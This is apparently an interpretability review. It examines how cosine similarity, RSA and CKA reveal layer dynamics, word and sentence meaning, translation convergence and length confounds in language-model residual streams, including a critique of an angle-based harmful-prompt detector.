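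Csordás and colleagues measured this score for the attention output, the MLP output and their sum at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They interpret a cosine near zero as writing new features, a negative cosine as erasing existing ones and a positive cosine as strengthening them. The average cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a few layers and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it changed sharply to positive, at about the depth where the relative length of the updates dropped. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested had a similar pattern.

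To check whether later layers depend on one another, they ran each prompt normally and again with a single block skipped, and measured how much each later block's update changed. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that a layer needed only rarely would still count. Skipping a block in the first half of the network often changed later updates substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's output about as much.

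In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the block only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Blocks in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from some at the very top. They conclude that these blocks mainly refine the prediction at the current position and do not compute results that later tokens reuse. The skipping experiments are much better evidence for this than the change of sign, because they test what happens when a layer is missing. However, they used ten problems from one field, so the maximum could depend heavily on a few unusual tokens.

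They give two caveats about the cosine. Models are thought to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles, and a new feature may overlap with old ones. Also, if an update both adds new features and erases or strengthens old ones, the cosine does not reveal the new ones. For example, an update might remove 10% of the stream and add a component at right angles to it that is 30% as long. The update's cosine with the stream is −0.32, which looks like erasure, although 90% of its squared length is new. The measurements also use raw activations, so a negative cosine might mean that a block shrinks the mean vector, which would not erase anything specific to the text.

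In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 models and recorded where the average cosine turns positive. The table gives that point as a fraction of the model's depth for everyday language questions (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24).

| Model | Blocks | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
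| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The change comes somewhat later than in Llama 3.1 70B, usually between 55% and 75% of the way through. Hu and colleagues conclude that this fraction is stable across model sizes and that models do not use more layers for harder problems. The figures broadly support these conclusions, since in all four Instruct models the change comes earlier on AIME24, the hardest set, than on GSM8K. But the fraction is not constant, and in the maths-trained 7B model it falls from 0.61 to 0.43 on GSM8K. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, the change did not come consistently later than in the models they were built from.

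### Directions change their role between layers

A concept's direction can turn sharply between two layers while the activations hardly turn. Let m, a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the average activation is 100m + 2.5a for formal sentences and 100m − 2.5a for informal ones. The direction that separates the two averages is a. If the next block adds 2.5b to the formal average and −2.5b to the informal one, the new separating direction is halfway between a and b. Its cosine with the old direction is 0.71, while each average has a cosine of 0.9997 with its value before the block.

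*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured such turning in four models with 28 to 34 layers. It looked at steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. It reports that the absolute cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 two layers apart and close to the random level eight layers apart, except that a direction built from risk-related personas kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

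Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found similar turning for 17 concepts in 29 base models. The paper defines a concept's direction as the difference between the average activations of sentences that express the concept and those of matched sentences that do not. Henry divided each network at the depths where the two groups were least distinct, which gave about two regions per concept. The absolute cosine between the directions at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73°. Estimation error alone would have given about 0.97. Over a single layer at the end of a region, the average was 0.83, well below the typical similarity of neighbouring activations. The preprint is by one independent researcher, and its second version withdrew several earlier claims, but these figures agree with the steering results.

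The separating direction turns across layers because blocks add new differences to the stream or remove old ones. "Rotation" describes this loosely, since a vector that one block writes stays in the stream until another block cancels it. The effect of a direction can also change without any turning, because each block has its own weights. The same vector may strongly affect the attention at layer 10 and have no effect at layer 20.

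Lawson and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a model to look for directions that keep their role across layers. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Because the residual stream preserves information, they expected a direction to become active at some layer and stay active. Most directions were active at several layers over many tokens, but for a single token a direction was usually active at only one layer, which varied between tokens. For a given direction, the variance in the layer where it was active was only 1% to 10% as large within a single token as over all tokens.

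The directions may still be present in the stream. The autoencoder kept only the 32 largest entries for each activation, so a direction could drop out because others had grown larger. Lawson and colleagues also tried mapping every layer towards the final layer's coordinates before training. They expected more directions to be active at several layers, but their measure of this fell across many tokens, so a simple change of coordinates between layers probably does not explain the result.

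Two concepts are therefore easiest to compare by computing their cosine at each layer and then averaging the cosines. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* recommends this order and argues that first averaging each concept's directions over layers would destroy the relationship, because a concept's directions at different layers are nearly orthogonal. Orthogonality alone would not have that effect, since both orders give the same answer if the directions have equal lengths and every dot product between directions from different layers is zero. Averaging the directions first is still riskier, because any similarity between different layers affects the result, and unnormalised vectors from late layers can dominate the average.

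### Comparing patterns of similarity

Another way to compare layers is to ask whether they arrange the same texts in the same way. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Jeong used to compare models, can also compare layers. If s(i, j) is the cosine between texts i and j at one layer and s′(i, j) is their cosine at another, then

RSA = correlation of s(i, j) with s′(i, j) over all pairs with i < j

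The correlation can be Pearson or rank-based, and for n texts it covers n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Subtracting each layer's mean vector before computing the cosines prevents differences between the means from affecting the comparison.

RSA can be 1 even if every activation is at right angles to its earlier version. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Rotating all three by 90° gives (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Each vector now has a cosine of 0 with its old version, but the three pairwise cosines are unchanged.

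Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products instead of cosines. Let H be the activations at one layer, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and let H′ be the activations for the same texts at another layer. After subtracting the average of each column, which is the same as mean-centring,

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the tables HHᵀ and H′H′ᵀ, each treated as one long vector. Each table contains the dot products of all pairs of centred activations, including each activation with itself. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike RSA on cosines, it gives more weight to texts with long centred activations.

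Three kinds of change to either layer leave CKA exactly the same:

- rotating or reflecting the whole space, which includes reordering the coordinates
- multiplying all activations by the same non-zero number
- adding the same vector to all activations

CKA doesn't change if every activation grows by the same factor between two layers. It can change if some activations grow more than others, or if we stretch coordinates by different amounts, so standardisation, whitening and a normalisation layer's gain can all alter it.

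Two layers can have a CKA of 1 without being interchangeable. If a block rotated every activation in the same way, CKA would be 1, but the next block's weights would not process the rotated activations as they did the originals. CKA can also miss large changes in directions with little variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and stays the same, while 50 others with a variance of 1 each change to something unrelated. A third of the total variance is then new, but CKA is still 100²/(100² + 50), or 0.995.

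Small samples inflate CKA. For two unrelated sets of n activations, each with k effective directions, the expected value is roughly k/(n + k). If activations used 4,096 dimensions equally, unrelated sets would score about 0.98 with 100 texts and about 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary along fewer effective directions, which reduces the error, and some estimators correct for it.

### How alike should layers be?

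Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how similar layers would be if every block added something unrelated to the others. Suppose the updates all have the same covariance matrix and no correlation with one another. The activation after l blocks then has l times that covariance, and the CKA between layers l and l + k is

l/(l + k)

Layers 20 and 21 would score 0.95 and layers 20 and 30 would score 0.67, even though every block had added new information. Gahtan and colleagues combine the scores for all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all layers are identical and L if all L layers are unrelated. For the uncorrelated updates, it is 2L/(L + 1), always below 2. A low effective depth is therefore not evidence that most of a model's layers are idle.

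Researchers measured 16 language models on 10,000 web passages, averaging the activations over each passage. In 15 of the models, effective depth was 20% to 44% lower than accumulation alone would produce, so their layers were more alike than expected. After further comparisons, the researchers attributed most of the gap to correlation between the updates. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that later blocks often strengthen what is already in the stream, although correlated updates can still be useful.

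Gahtan and colleagues also compared nine of the models with untrained copies and emphasised that the ratio of effective depth to the number of layers changed by at most 0.018. This ratio understates the effect of training because it is always low in deep models. In Qwen3.5 2B, effective depth fell from about 1.5 before training to 1.1 after it, close to the minimum of 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.5.

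The first token can also distort these results. Llama 3.1 8B has a 310-fold spike in the norm at the first position in layer 2, and excluding the beginning-of-sequence token widened the model's gap from 24% to 41%. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference value, but it fell below when Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's activation to the same length before averaging.

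## What do angles show about the meaning of words and prompts?

The word "dog" has the same embedding in every sentence, but if information from the surrounding text comes to dominate in later layers, the activations for "dog" in different sentences should point in increasingly different directions. Ethayarajh tested this in BERT and GPT-2 with two averages. For a word with activations x₁, …, xₙ in n different contexts at one layer,

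self-similarity = average of cos(xⱼ, xₖ) over all pairs with j ≠ k

For a sentence whose n words have activations x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄,

intra-sentence similarity = average of cos(xᵢ, x̄) over all n words

A self-similarity of 1 means context has no effect on a word's direction. A high intra-sentence similarity means the words in a sentence point in similar directions. Ethayarajh subtracted the layer's baseline similarity from both scores.

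### One word in many contexts

Self-similarity fell with depth in both models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values despite having few senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects self-similarity more than its number of meanings does. Intra-sentence similarity mostly fell with depth in BERT but stayed above 0.20 in all layers except one. In GPT-2, it was close to zero in most layers.

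The near-zero self-similarity in GPT-2's last layer results largely from subtracting the baseline, b. The adjusted score cannot exceed 1 − b, so if b is 0.99, even identical activations score 0.01.

The intra-sentence scores have a different problem. The baseline compares two words with each other, while the score compares each word with an average that includes it. Suppose the n words of a sentence have activations of equal length and are no more alike than random words, with an average pairwise cosine of b. Then

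intra-sentence similarity = √((1 + (n − 1)b) / n)

For ten words and b = 0.4, the formula gives 0.68, or 0.28 after subtracting the baseline. An adjusted score above 0.20 in BERT is therefore weak evidence that words in the same sentence are unusually similar. For GPT-2, with b = 0.6, the formula gives an adjusted score of 0.20, well above the measured values. The assumption of equal lengths probably fails for GPT-2, because the first token's activation is long enough to dominate the average.

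Ethayarajh also reports that one fixed vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in the word's activations. In BERT, this was true even before any baseline adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with the published definition. By that definition, the share explained should be at least about equal to the word's unadjusted self-similarity, and it should be 1 if all the activations are identical. The calculation may have subtracted each word's average activation first, which would remove the fixed part it was meant to measure.

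Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the two similarity measurements after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the baseline. Self-similarity then stayed high in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, so these models seem to preserve the identity of a word throughout. Intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth. This may also be true of newer models, since *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that tokens of the same prompt become more similar over the layers of Llama.

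Words in the same text may become more similar because their activations all come to encode its topic. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise a document's topic from the average activation of either its content words or its function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. In early layers, the classifiers were much less accurate with function words than with content words, but in deeper layers they were almost as accurate. This could also explain why "the" and "of" have low self-similarity, since their activations would vary with the topic of the document.

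### Shared spelling and shared sense

Two occurrences of "bank" may have similar activations because they share a spelling or because they share a sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses cosines to score the influence of lexical identity. The score is lower when a model separates a word's senses more strongly.

| Model | Layer 0 | Lowest reported value | Last reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
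| GPT-2 | 0.735 | 0.290 (layer 11) | 0.290 (layer 11) |
| BERT | 0.662 | 0.209 (layer 11) | 0.209 (layer 11) |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 0.250 (layer 6) | 0.542 (layer 11) |
| Pythia 12B | 0.913 | 0.360 (layer 15) | 0.422 (layer 20) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.911 | 0.262 (layer 10) | 0.476 (layer 20) |

In three of the five models, the score falls with depth and then rises again, although the paper describes it only as falling. In ELECTRA, it more than doubles after layer 6. The figures for the two largest models cover only every fifth layer and stop at layer 20, about halfway through each network.

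In a decoder-only model, the activation at "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect "river", because "river" comes later. Comparing it with the activation at "bank" in "the river bank" would therefore show a difference in available context, even though the word has the same sense in both phrases.

Position and grammatical role can also increase the distance between two occurrences of a word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) controls for this in Llama 3.2 3B by comparing the cosine distance between two senses of a word with the distance between two uses that differ only in word order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The sense of "cat" is the same in both sentences, so any distance must come from position, role or the preceding words. We should attribute the distance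 between two senses to meaning only if it is larger than the distance caused by word order.

### Do a model's word associations match its angles?

If angles between words reflect meaning, they should help predict which words a model treats as related. *From Associations to Activations* tests this by giving eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks from psychology, using 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model picks the two words most closely related to a cue word from up to 16 candidates, and repeats this with new candidates until it has compared the cue with every other noun. In the free-association task, it lists five words it associates with the cue, and repeats this 126 times per cue. Two cues count as similar if they lead to similar answers.

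The study obtains each noun's activation in four ways. One averages the activations from 50 web sentences that contain the noun. The other three each put the noun into a fixed prompt, either "What is the meaning of the word …?" or the instructions for one of the two tasks. Fixed prompts keep the preceding text the same for every noun, which removes most differences in context and position. The study then mean-centres the activations, computes the cosine for each pair of nouns and uses RSA to compare the resulting table with several others.

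| Compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

These are averages over all models, layers and extraction methods. Forced choice probably does better because it compares every pair of nouns directly, while free associations are scattered over a large vocabulary and seldom overlap. The paper says forced choice recovers 58% of the alignment found with other models' activations. That figure is a ratio of correlations, and the ratio of explained variance is about 34%.

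In a stricter test, the regression predicted cosines between nouns that were not used to fit it. With FastText, BERT and the other models' activations as predictors, the average R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.569. Adding the two behavioural measures raised it to 0.587, so a model's own answers add little to the prediction from other models' activations. The agreement between models is consistent with a shared representation of meaning, but spelling and word frequency could also contribute, since every model processed the same nouns in the same contexts.

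Without mean-centring, the average R² fell from 0.587 to 0.503, and the contribution of behaviour fell from 0.018 to 0.010. For the best layer of each model and method, the averages are much closer, at 0.691 with centring and 0.665 without. Centring also changes the cosines that the regression predicts, so the higher R² shows that centred cosines are more predictable but does not necessarily show that they measure meaning better. However, Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human word-similarity ratings also favoured centring in most models.

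### Can an angle reveal a harmful prompt?

Baselines for whole prompts also differ between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that the last-token activations of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, but about 0.8 in Pythia.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses angles to detect harmful prompts. The method finds the first principal component of the last-token activations of 200 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. It then measures the angle between this direction and a new prompt's activation. The method treats a prompt as more suspicious the further its angle is above or below the average for ordinary prompts.

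The test data consisted of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 520 further Alpaca instructions, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound aggressive, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?" Llorente-Saguer tested three versions of each of two small models: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and an "abliterated" version without the direction that produces refusals.

The table gives the average angles in degrees, with standard deviations in brackets. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt is scored as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

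| Model | Ordinary | Harmful | XSTest | AUROC, harmful vs ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, base | 67 (16) | 104 (1.9) | 63 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, instruction-tuned | 67 (15) | 103 (1.7) | 63 | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, abliterated | 67 (15) | 103 (1.8) | 63 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, base | 104 (11) | 78 (1.9) | 104 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 101 (10) | 75 (2.0) | 102 | 0.942 |
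| Qwen2.5 0.5B, abliterated | 109 (14) | 75 (3.0) | 112 | 0.937 |

The AUROC for harmful prompts against XSTest prompts was 1.000 in all six models. Because abliteration hardly changed the scores, Llorente-Saguer concludes that models represent harmful intent separately from the mechanism that makes them refuse.

A difference in format could produce the same results. AdvBench prompts are mostly commands without final punctuation, while XSTest prompts are mostly questions that end in a question mark. The method uses only the last token, which may therefore indicate which data set a prompt comes from. In Qwen3.5, harmful and XSTest prompts were perfectly separable at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has combined little information from different words. This suggests a surface cue, which would also remain after removal of the refusal direction.

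The narrow spread of the harmful prompts' angles doesn't show that the prompts resemble one another. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench's repetitive wording may cause it. But the angles between random directions and any fixed direction in a space with 1,024 coordinates, the width of Qwen3.5 0.8B, would have a standard deviation of about 1.8°, almost exactly the measured value. The narrow spread requires only that the harmful prompts vary little along the chosen direction, which was selected because ordinary prompts vary a lot along it.

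Llorente-Saguer also reports that harmful prompts lie on opposite sides of ordinary ones in the two model families and considers the cause an open question. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing it in the base Qwen3.5 model changes the angles from 67° and 104° to 113° and 76°, close to the 104° and 78° of the base Qwen2.5 model. The sign does not affect the detector, which treats deviations on both sides alike.

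Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the study covers only one developer's models, that the layer was chosen using the evaluation data, and that nobody has tested the detector against prompts written to evade it. AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers, so the choice of layer matters little. A more informative test would use harmful and harmless requests with the same format, length and final token.

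### What a question mark does to the score

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, object to cosine similarity because it is sensitive to small changes in formatting. They tested 450 XSTest prompts with and without a final question mark. Over the layers, cosine similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the question mark and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it.

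This is probably because they compared last-token activations. If every prompt ends in a question mark, those activations start from the same embedding, so their cosine is near 1. Without the question mark, the prompts end in different words, whose embeddings are nearly unrelated. As the model adds information from the rest of each prompt, the average cosines with and without the question mark become equal. This is a serious objection to comparing prompts with different endings in early layers. The objection is weaker in late layers, although equal averages do not guarantee that the same pairs score highest in both forms.

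Liu and colleagues propose a different measure, which finds principal components from the activations of all layers together. Prompts' positions along the first component correlated above 0.98 between the two forms at every layer. These positions are stable, but a single direction can be insensitive to punctuation and still miss most differences in meaning. It is simpler to give all prompts the same ending, or to remove final punctuation, as Liu and colleagues do in their other analyses. Prompts with the same final phrase are easier to compare, because removing punctuation still leaves different last words.

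### Separating meaning from wording

Suppose we compare "The doctor hired the lawyer." with four other sentences:

| Compared sentence | Content words | Topic | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer hired the doctor." | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| "An attorney got a job from a physician." | Different | Same | Different | Same |
| "The pilot called the farmer." | Different | Different | Same | Different |
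| "Rain fell all night." | Different | Different | Different | Different |

If the paraphrase about the attorney scores higher than the sentence about rain, the shared topic could explain it. If it also scores higher than "The lawyer hired the doctor.", neither topic, syntax nor shared words can explain that, and meaning is a much better explanation. All five sentences end in a full stop, so they share the same last token, but that token comes at a later position in the paraphrase because the paraphrase is longer. Adding neutral words at the start of the shorter sentences would remove that difference.

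In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, paraphrases had low similarity in early layers and high similarity in central layers, while the similarity of sentences with matching syntax changed little with depth. Shared words are unlikely to explain the rise, because the effect of shared words should be strongest near the input, where each activation mostly reflects its own token. The rise could still come from topic, which paraphrases also share.

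The paper also tests whether syntax and meaning occupy different directions. It averages the activations of sentences that share a structure or a meaning, then removes the component along that average from the sentences being compared. This lowers their similarity more than removing the average of an unrelated control group does, so the shared direction is specific to the group and not just common to all sentences.

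According to the paper, subtracting the average itself, instead of the component along it, can create false similarity. For example, x = (1, 0, 0) and y = (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. If the average is z = (0, 0, 2), neither vector has a component along it, so removing that component changes nothing. Subtracting z gives (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), which have a cosine of 0.8 because both now contain −z.

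*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) learns separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in Pythia 410M, then tests retrieval within them. For each sentence, one task is to find its only paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammatical template, and the other is to find the only sentence with the same template among 70 with the same meaning. The paper reports that retrieval works well in both tasks. It notes that success with paraphrases is not very surprising, because they often share many tokens with the original. Success with syntax is more informative, because sentences with the same template shared few tokens. Since the study trained the subspaces for this purpose, the result shows that the activations contain this information but does not show that it dominates ordinary cosine similarity between full activations.

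*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) controls for wording by keeping token counts identical. It either reverses a relation between two people or keeps the relation and changes their names, such as from Alice and Bob to Clara and David. Changing the names should affect a measure more than reversing the relation if the measure mainly reflects words, and less if it reflects who did what. The paper reports that relational changes affect late layers of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, it measures patterns of covariance between tokens instead of the cosine between activations, and has only 30 valid pairs for Pythia and 20 for Qwen.

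### Which layers reflect meaning?

The layer that best matches meaning depends on how the analyst obtains the activations. In *From Associations to Activations*, the match with forced choice peaked about 30% of the way through the network for the three fixed prompts, but about 72% for averages over web sentences. The paper suggests that natural sentences mix different senses and topics into the average, which weakens the signal from the word itself. A claim that meaning is strongest in a particular layer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the pooling method.

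The evidence suggests that angles best reflect the meaning of sentences in the central layers, where paraphrases become similar despite their different wording. Translations follow a similar pattern, which is useful evidence because they can share even fewer tokens. The identity of a single word, however, seems to remain recoverable at every depth, at least in the small models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. A high cosine between two uses of the same word in a central layer can therefore reflect both the word and its context.

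The evidence is weaker for finer distinctions. The relation-reversal test suggests that late layers encode who did what to whom, but the study was small and used a different measure, so it can't establish that cosine similarity reflects this distinction. The claim that angles distinguish harmful intent does not yet hold up at any layer when format is controlled for.

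## Do translations of one text converge inside the model?

"The dog is asleep" and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens, so their activations start out nearly unrelated. Many researchers think the two become similar in the middle layers, where the model represents what the sentences mean, and separate again near the output, where it has to choose words in one language. A stronger claim is that one language serves as a hub, so a model trained mostly on English would represent every text in a form close to English. A code model might do the same with Python.

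If translations converge inside the model, their activations must have a higher cosine similarity than those of unrelated sentences in the same two languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from professional translators. They put each sentence into a template, computed the cosine similarity between each pair's last-token activations, and subtracted the average for non-matching pairs at the same layer. Translations scored above this baseline in Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2 (trained mostly on Chinese) and BLOOM (trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages). The gap was largest in the middle layers.

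This is good evidence of convergence, but the exact position of the peak is less certain because subtracting a baseline does not put layers on the same scale. Non-matching sentences also tend to differ in topic, names and numbers, so the result shows that translations come to share at least their subject matter, but not necessarily finer details of meaning.

Programs that do the same thing in different programming languages follow a similar pattern. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that the average cosine between versions of the same algorithm was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

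### What is the evidence that English is the hub?

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar argue that the hub claim may result from a flawed metric. They write that the two best-known papers supporting the claim rely on the cosine between mean-pooled activations, but neither paper does.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, mainly used the logit lens, which applies the readout to an activation from an earlier layer to give a probability for every token as if the model ended there. They gave Llama 2 models prompts with one obvious next word, such as the Chinese translation of the French "fleur", and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and the English "flower".

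In the 80-layer version, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word was more probable in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word in the last ten. The only cosines in this analysis are between an activation and the vocabulary vectors in the unembedding matrix. They stayed low until about layer 70, so most of the activation pointed in directions that barely affect the predicted token. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent concepts with a bias towards English, rather than literally translating into English.

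Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to longer generated texts. For each word a model produced, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. Mandarin is the clearest case, because words spelled the same as in English can inflate the figures for French, German and Dutch. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but function words seldom did in Llama and Aya.

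Schut and colleagues also added steering vectors to the residual stream to make the models write about a chosen topic. When the output was not English, vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. They used cosine similarity to compare steering vectors for the same concept in different languages and found it fairly high in the early middle layers, but this comparison is a minor part of their evidence.

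Wu and colleagues found that the logit lens favoured Chinese in the middle layers of Baichuan 2, even for English text. The hub language therefore seems to depend more on which language dominates the training data than on anything special about English. BLOOM had no clear hub language, and the nearest tokens in its middle layers were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still converged in BLOOM, so convergence does not require a hub language.

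The logit lens may itself be biased towards English. If the middle layers contain a shared component that favours common tokens, as the outlier dimensions in several models' last layers do, it could raise the probability of English tokens in general. This could help explain why the lens gives "flower" a higher probability than its Chinese equivalent, but not why it finds "flower" instead of some other English word.

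### How averaging makes long texts look alike

Mitra and Kumar misdescribe these two papers, but they raise a real problem with text length. In the mean-plus-noise model they start from, averaging over n tokens leaves the mean vector m unchanged but divides the noise's average squared norm by n. The averages of two long texts therefore both lie close to m, even if the texts are unrelated.

Let d be the number of coordinates and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For two unrelated texts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, the formula is

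expected cosine ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/n₁) × √(1 + ρ/n₂)), with ρ = σ²d / ‖m‖²

Here ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the mean. Mitra and Kumar simulate an example with random vectors in which ‖m‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, so ρ = 40.96. Two 100-token texts then have an expected cosine of 1/1.4096, or about 0.71. If one of them has 50 tokens instead, the expected cosine is 1/(1.187 × 1.349), or about 0.62. For two single tokens, it is about 0.02.

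| Tokens in first text | Tokens in second text | Length ratio (shorter/longer) | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 333 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.96 |

The effect is much smaller when the shared mean is long. If single tokens have a baseline cosine of 0.6, as in GPT-2's middle layers, ρ is about 0.67, and shortening one text from 100 to 50 tokens lowers the cosine only from 0.993 to 0.990. Mitra and Kumar describe ρ as a measure of anisotropy, but it is closer to the inverse, since a long shared mean makes ρ small. In CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, they found almost no length effect after mean pooling and attributed this to low anisotropy and a small ρ. That explanation is undermined because low anisotropy would make ρ large.

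The formula also overstates how similar unrelated long texts become. Tokens in one text share a topic, so their deviations from the mean are correlated and do not fully average out. The cosine between unrelated texts should therefore level off below 1.

Mean-centring removes the length effect for unrelated texts, whose expected cosine is then about 0 at any length, but not for translations. Suppose each token's activation, in both a text and its translation, also contains the same vector t for the text's meaning. After we subtract m, averaging preserves t and shrinks the noise, so the formula applies with ‖t‖ in place of ‖m‖. If t has length 10, two 100-token translations have a cosine of 0.71, while a 100-token text and its 50-token translation have a cosine of 0.62. The second cosine is lower even though the texts in both pairs have the same meaning, so centred comparisons also need texts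 of similar length.

### Does length explain the similarity of programs and translations?

Mitra and Kumar tested for a length effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language other than Python, they calculated "Python proximity", its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. They then measured how much of the variation in Python proximity the length ratio explained (R²), and repeated the test on English–French and English–German sentence pairs in Mistral 7B. The last two columns replace cosine with CKA, which compares patterns of similarity among tokens.

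| Model and texts | R² for Python proximity, cosine | R² for similarity, cosine | R² for similarity, CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, code | 0.72 | 0.76 | below 0.001 | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama 7B Python, code | 0.75 | 0.79 | below 0.001 | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama 13B, code | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, code | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B, English–French | – | 0.23 | below 0.001 | 0.9997 |
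| Mistral 7B, English–German | – | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.9997 |

For code, adding syntax-tree depth and the share of common tokens explained at most about 1% more of the variation. Length ratio is therefore a serious confound in these comparisons.

However, Mitra and Kumar's explanation of the Python result contradicts their own formula. They write that Python's short programs inflate its similarity to other languages, but the formula implies that shorter texts have lower cosines. In the earlier example, if a Python program has 50 tokens and the other versions have 100, Python has a cosine of 0.62 with each of them and they have a cosine of 0.71 with one another, so Python proximity is −0.09. If all the programs have 100 tokens, it is 0. Python proximity therefore rises as lengths become more equal, which matches the positive slope in their data, but this means that Python's short programs hide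 any special closeness to the other languages.

The length ratio is also the wrong variable for testing the formula, because the formula depends on the two lengths separately. In the table of expected cosines, pairs with a ratio of 1 range from 0.20 to 0.96. In the simulation with random vectors, one text always had 100 tokens and the other had up to 333, so a ratio further from 1 meant a longer second text and a higher cosine. The formula therefore predicts a negative slope in that simulation.

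Massive activations could explain why the length ratio itself matters. Suppose the first token's activation has length 46 in both texts and always points the same way. The other tokens have length 1, a baseline cosine of 0.25 and a mean at right angles to the first token. Two texts with 50 ordinary tokens each then have a pooled cosine of about 0.99, as do two with 200 each. A text with 50 and one with 200 have a pooled cosine of only about 0.79, because the first token makes up a larger part of the shorter text's average. This explanation would apply only if the averages included the first position. Alternatively, versions of similar length may be closer translations, so the length ratio would partly measure real similarity.

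### Does CKA remove the problem?

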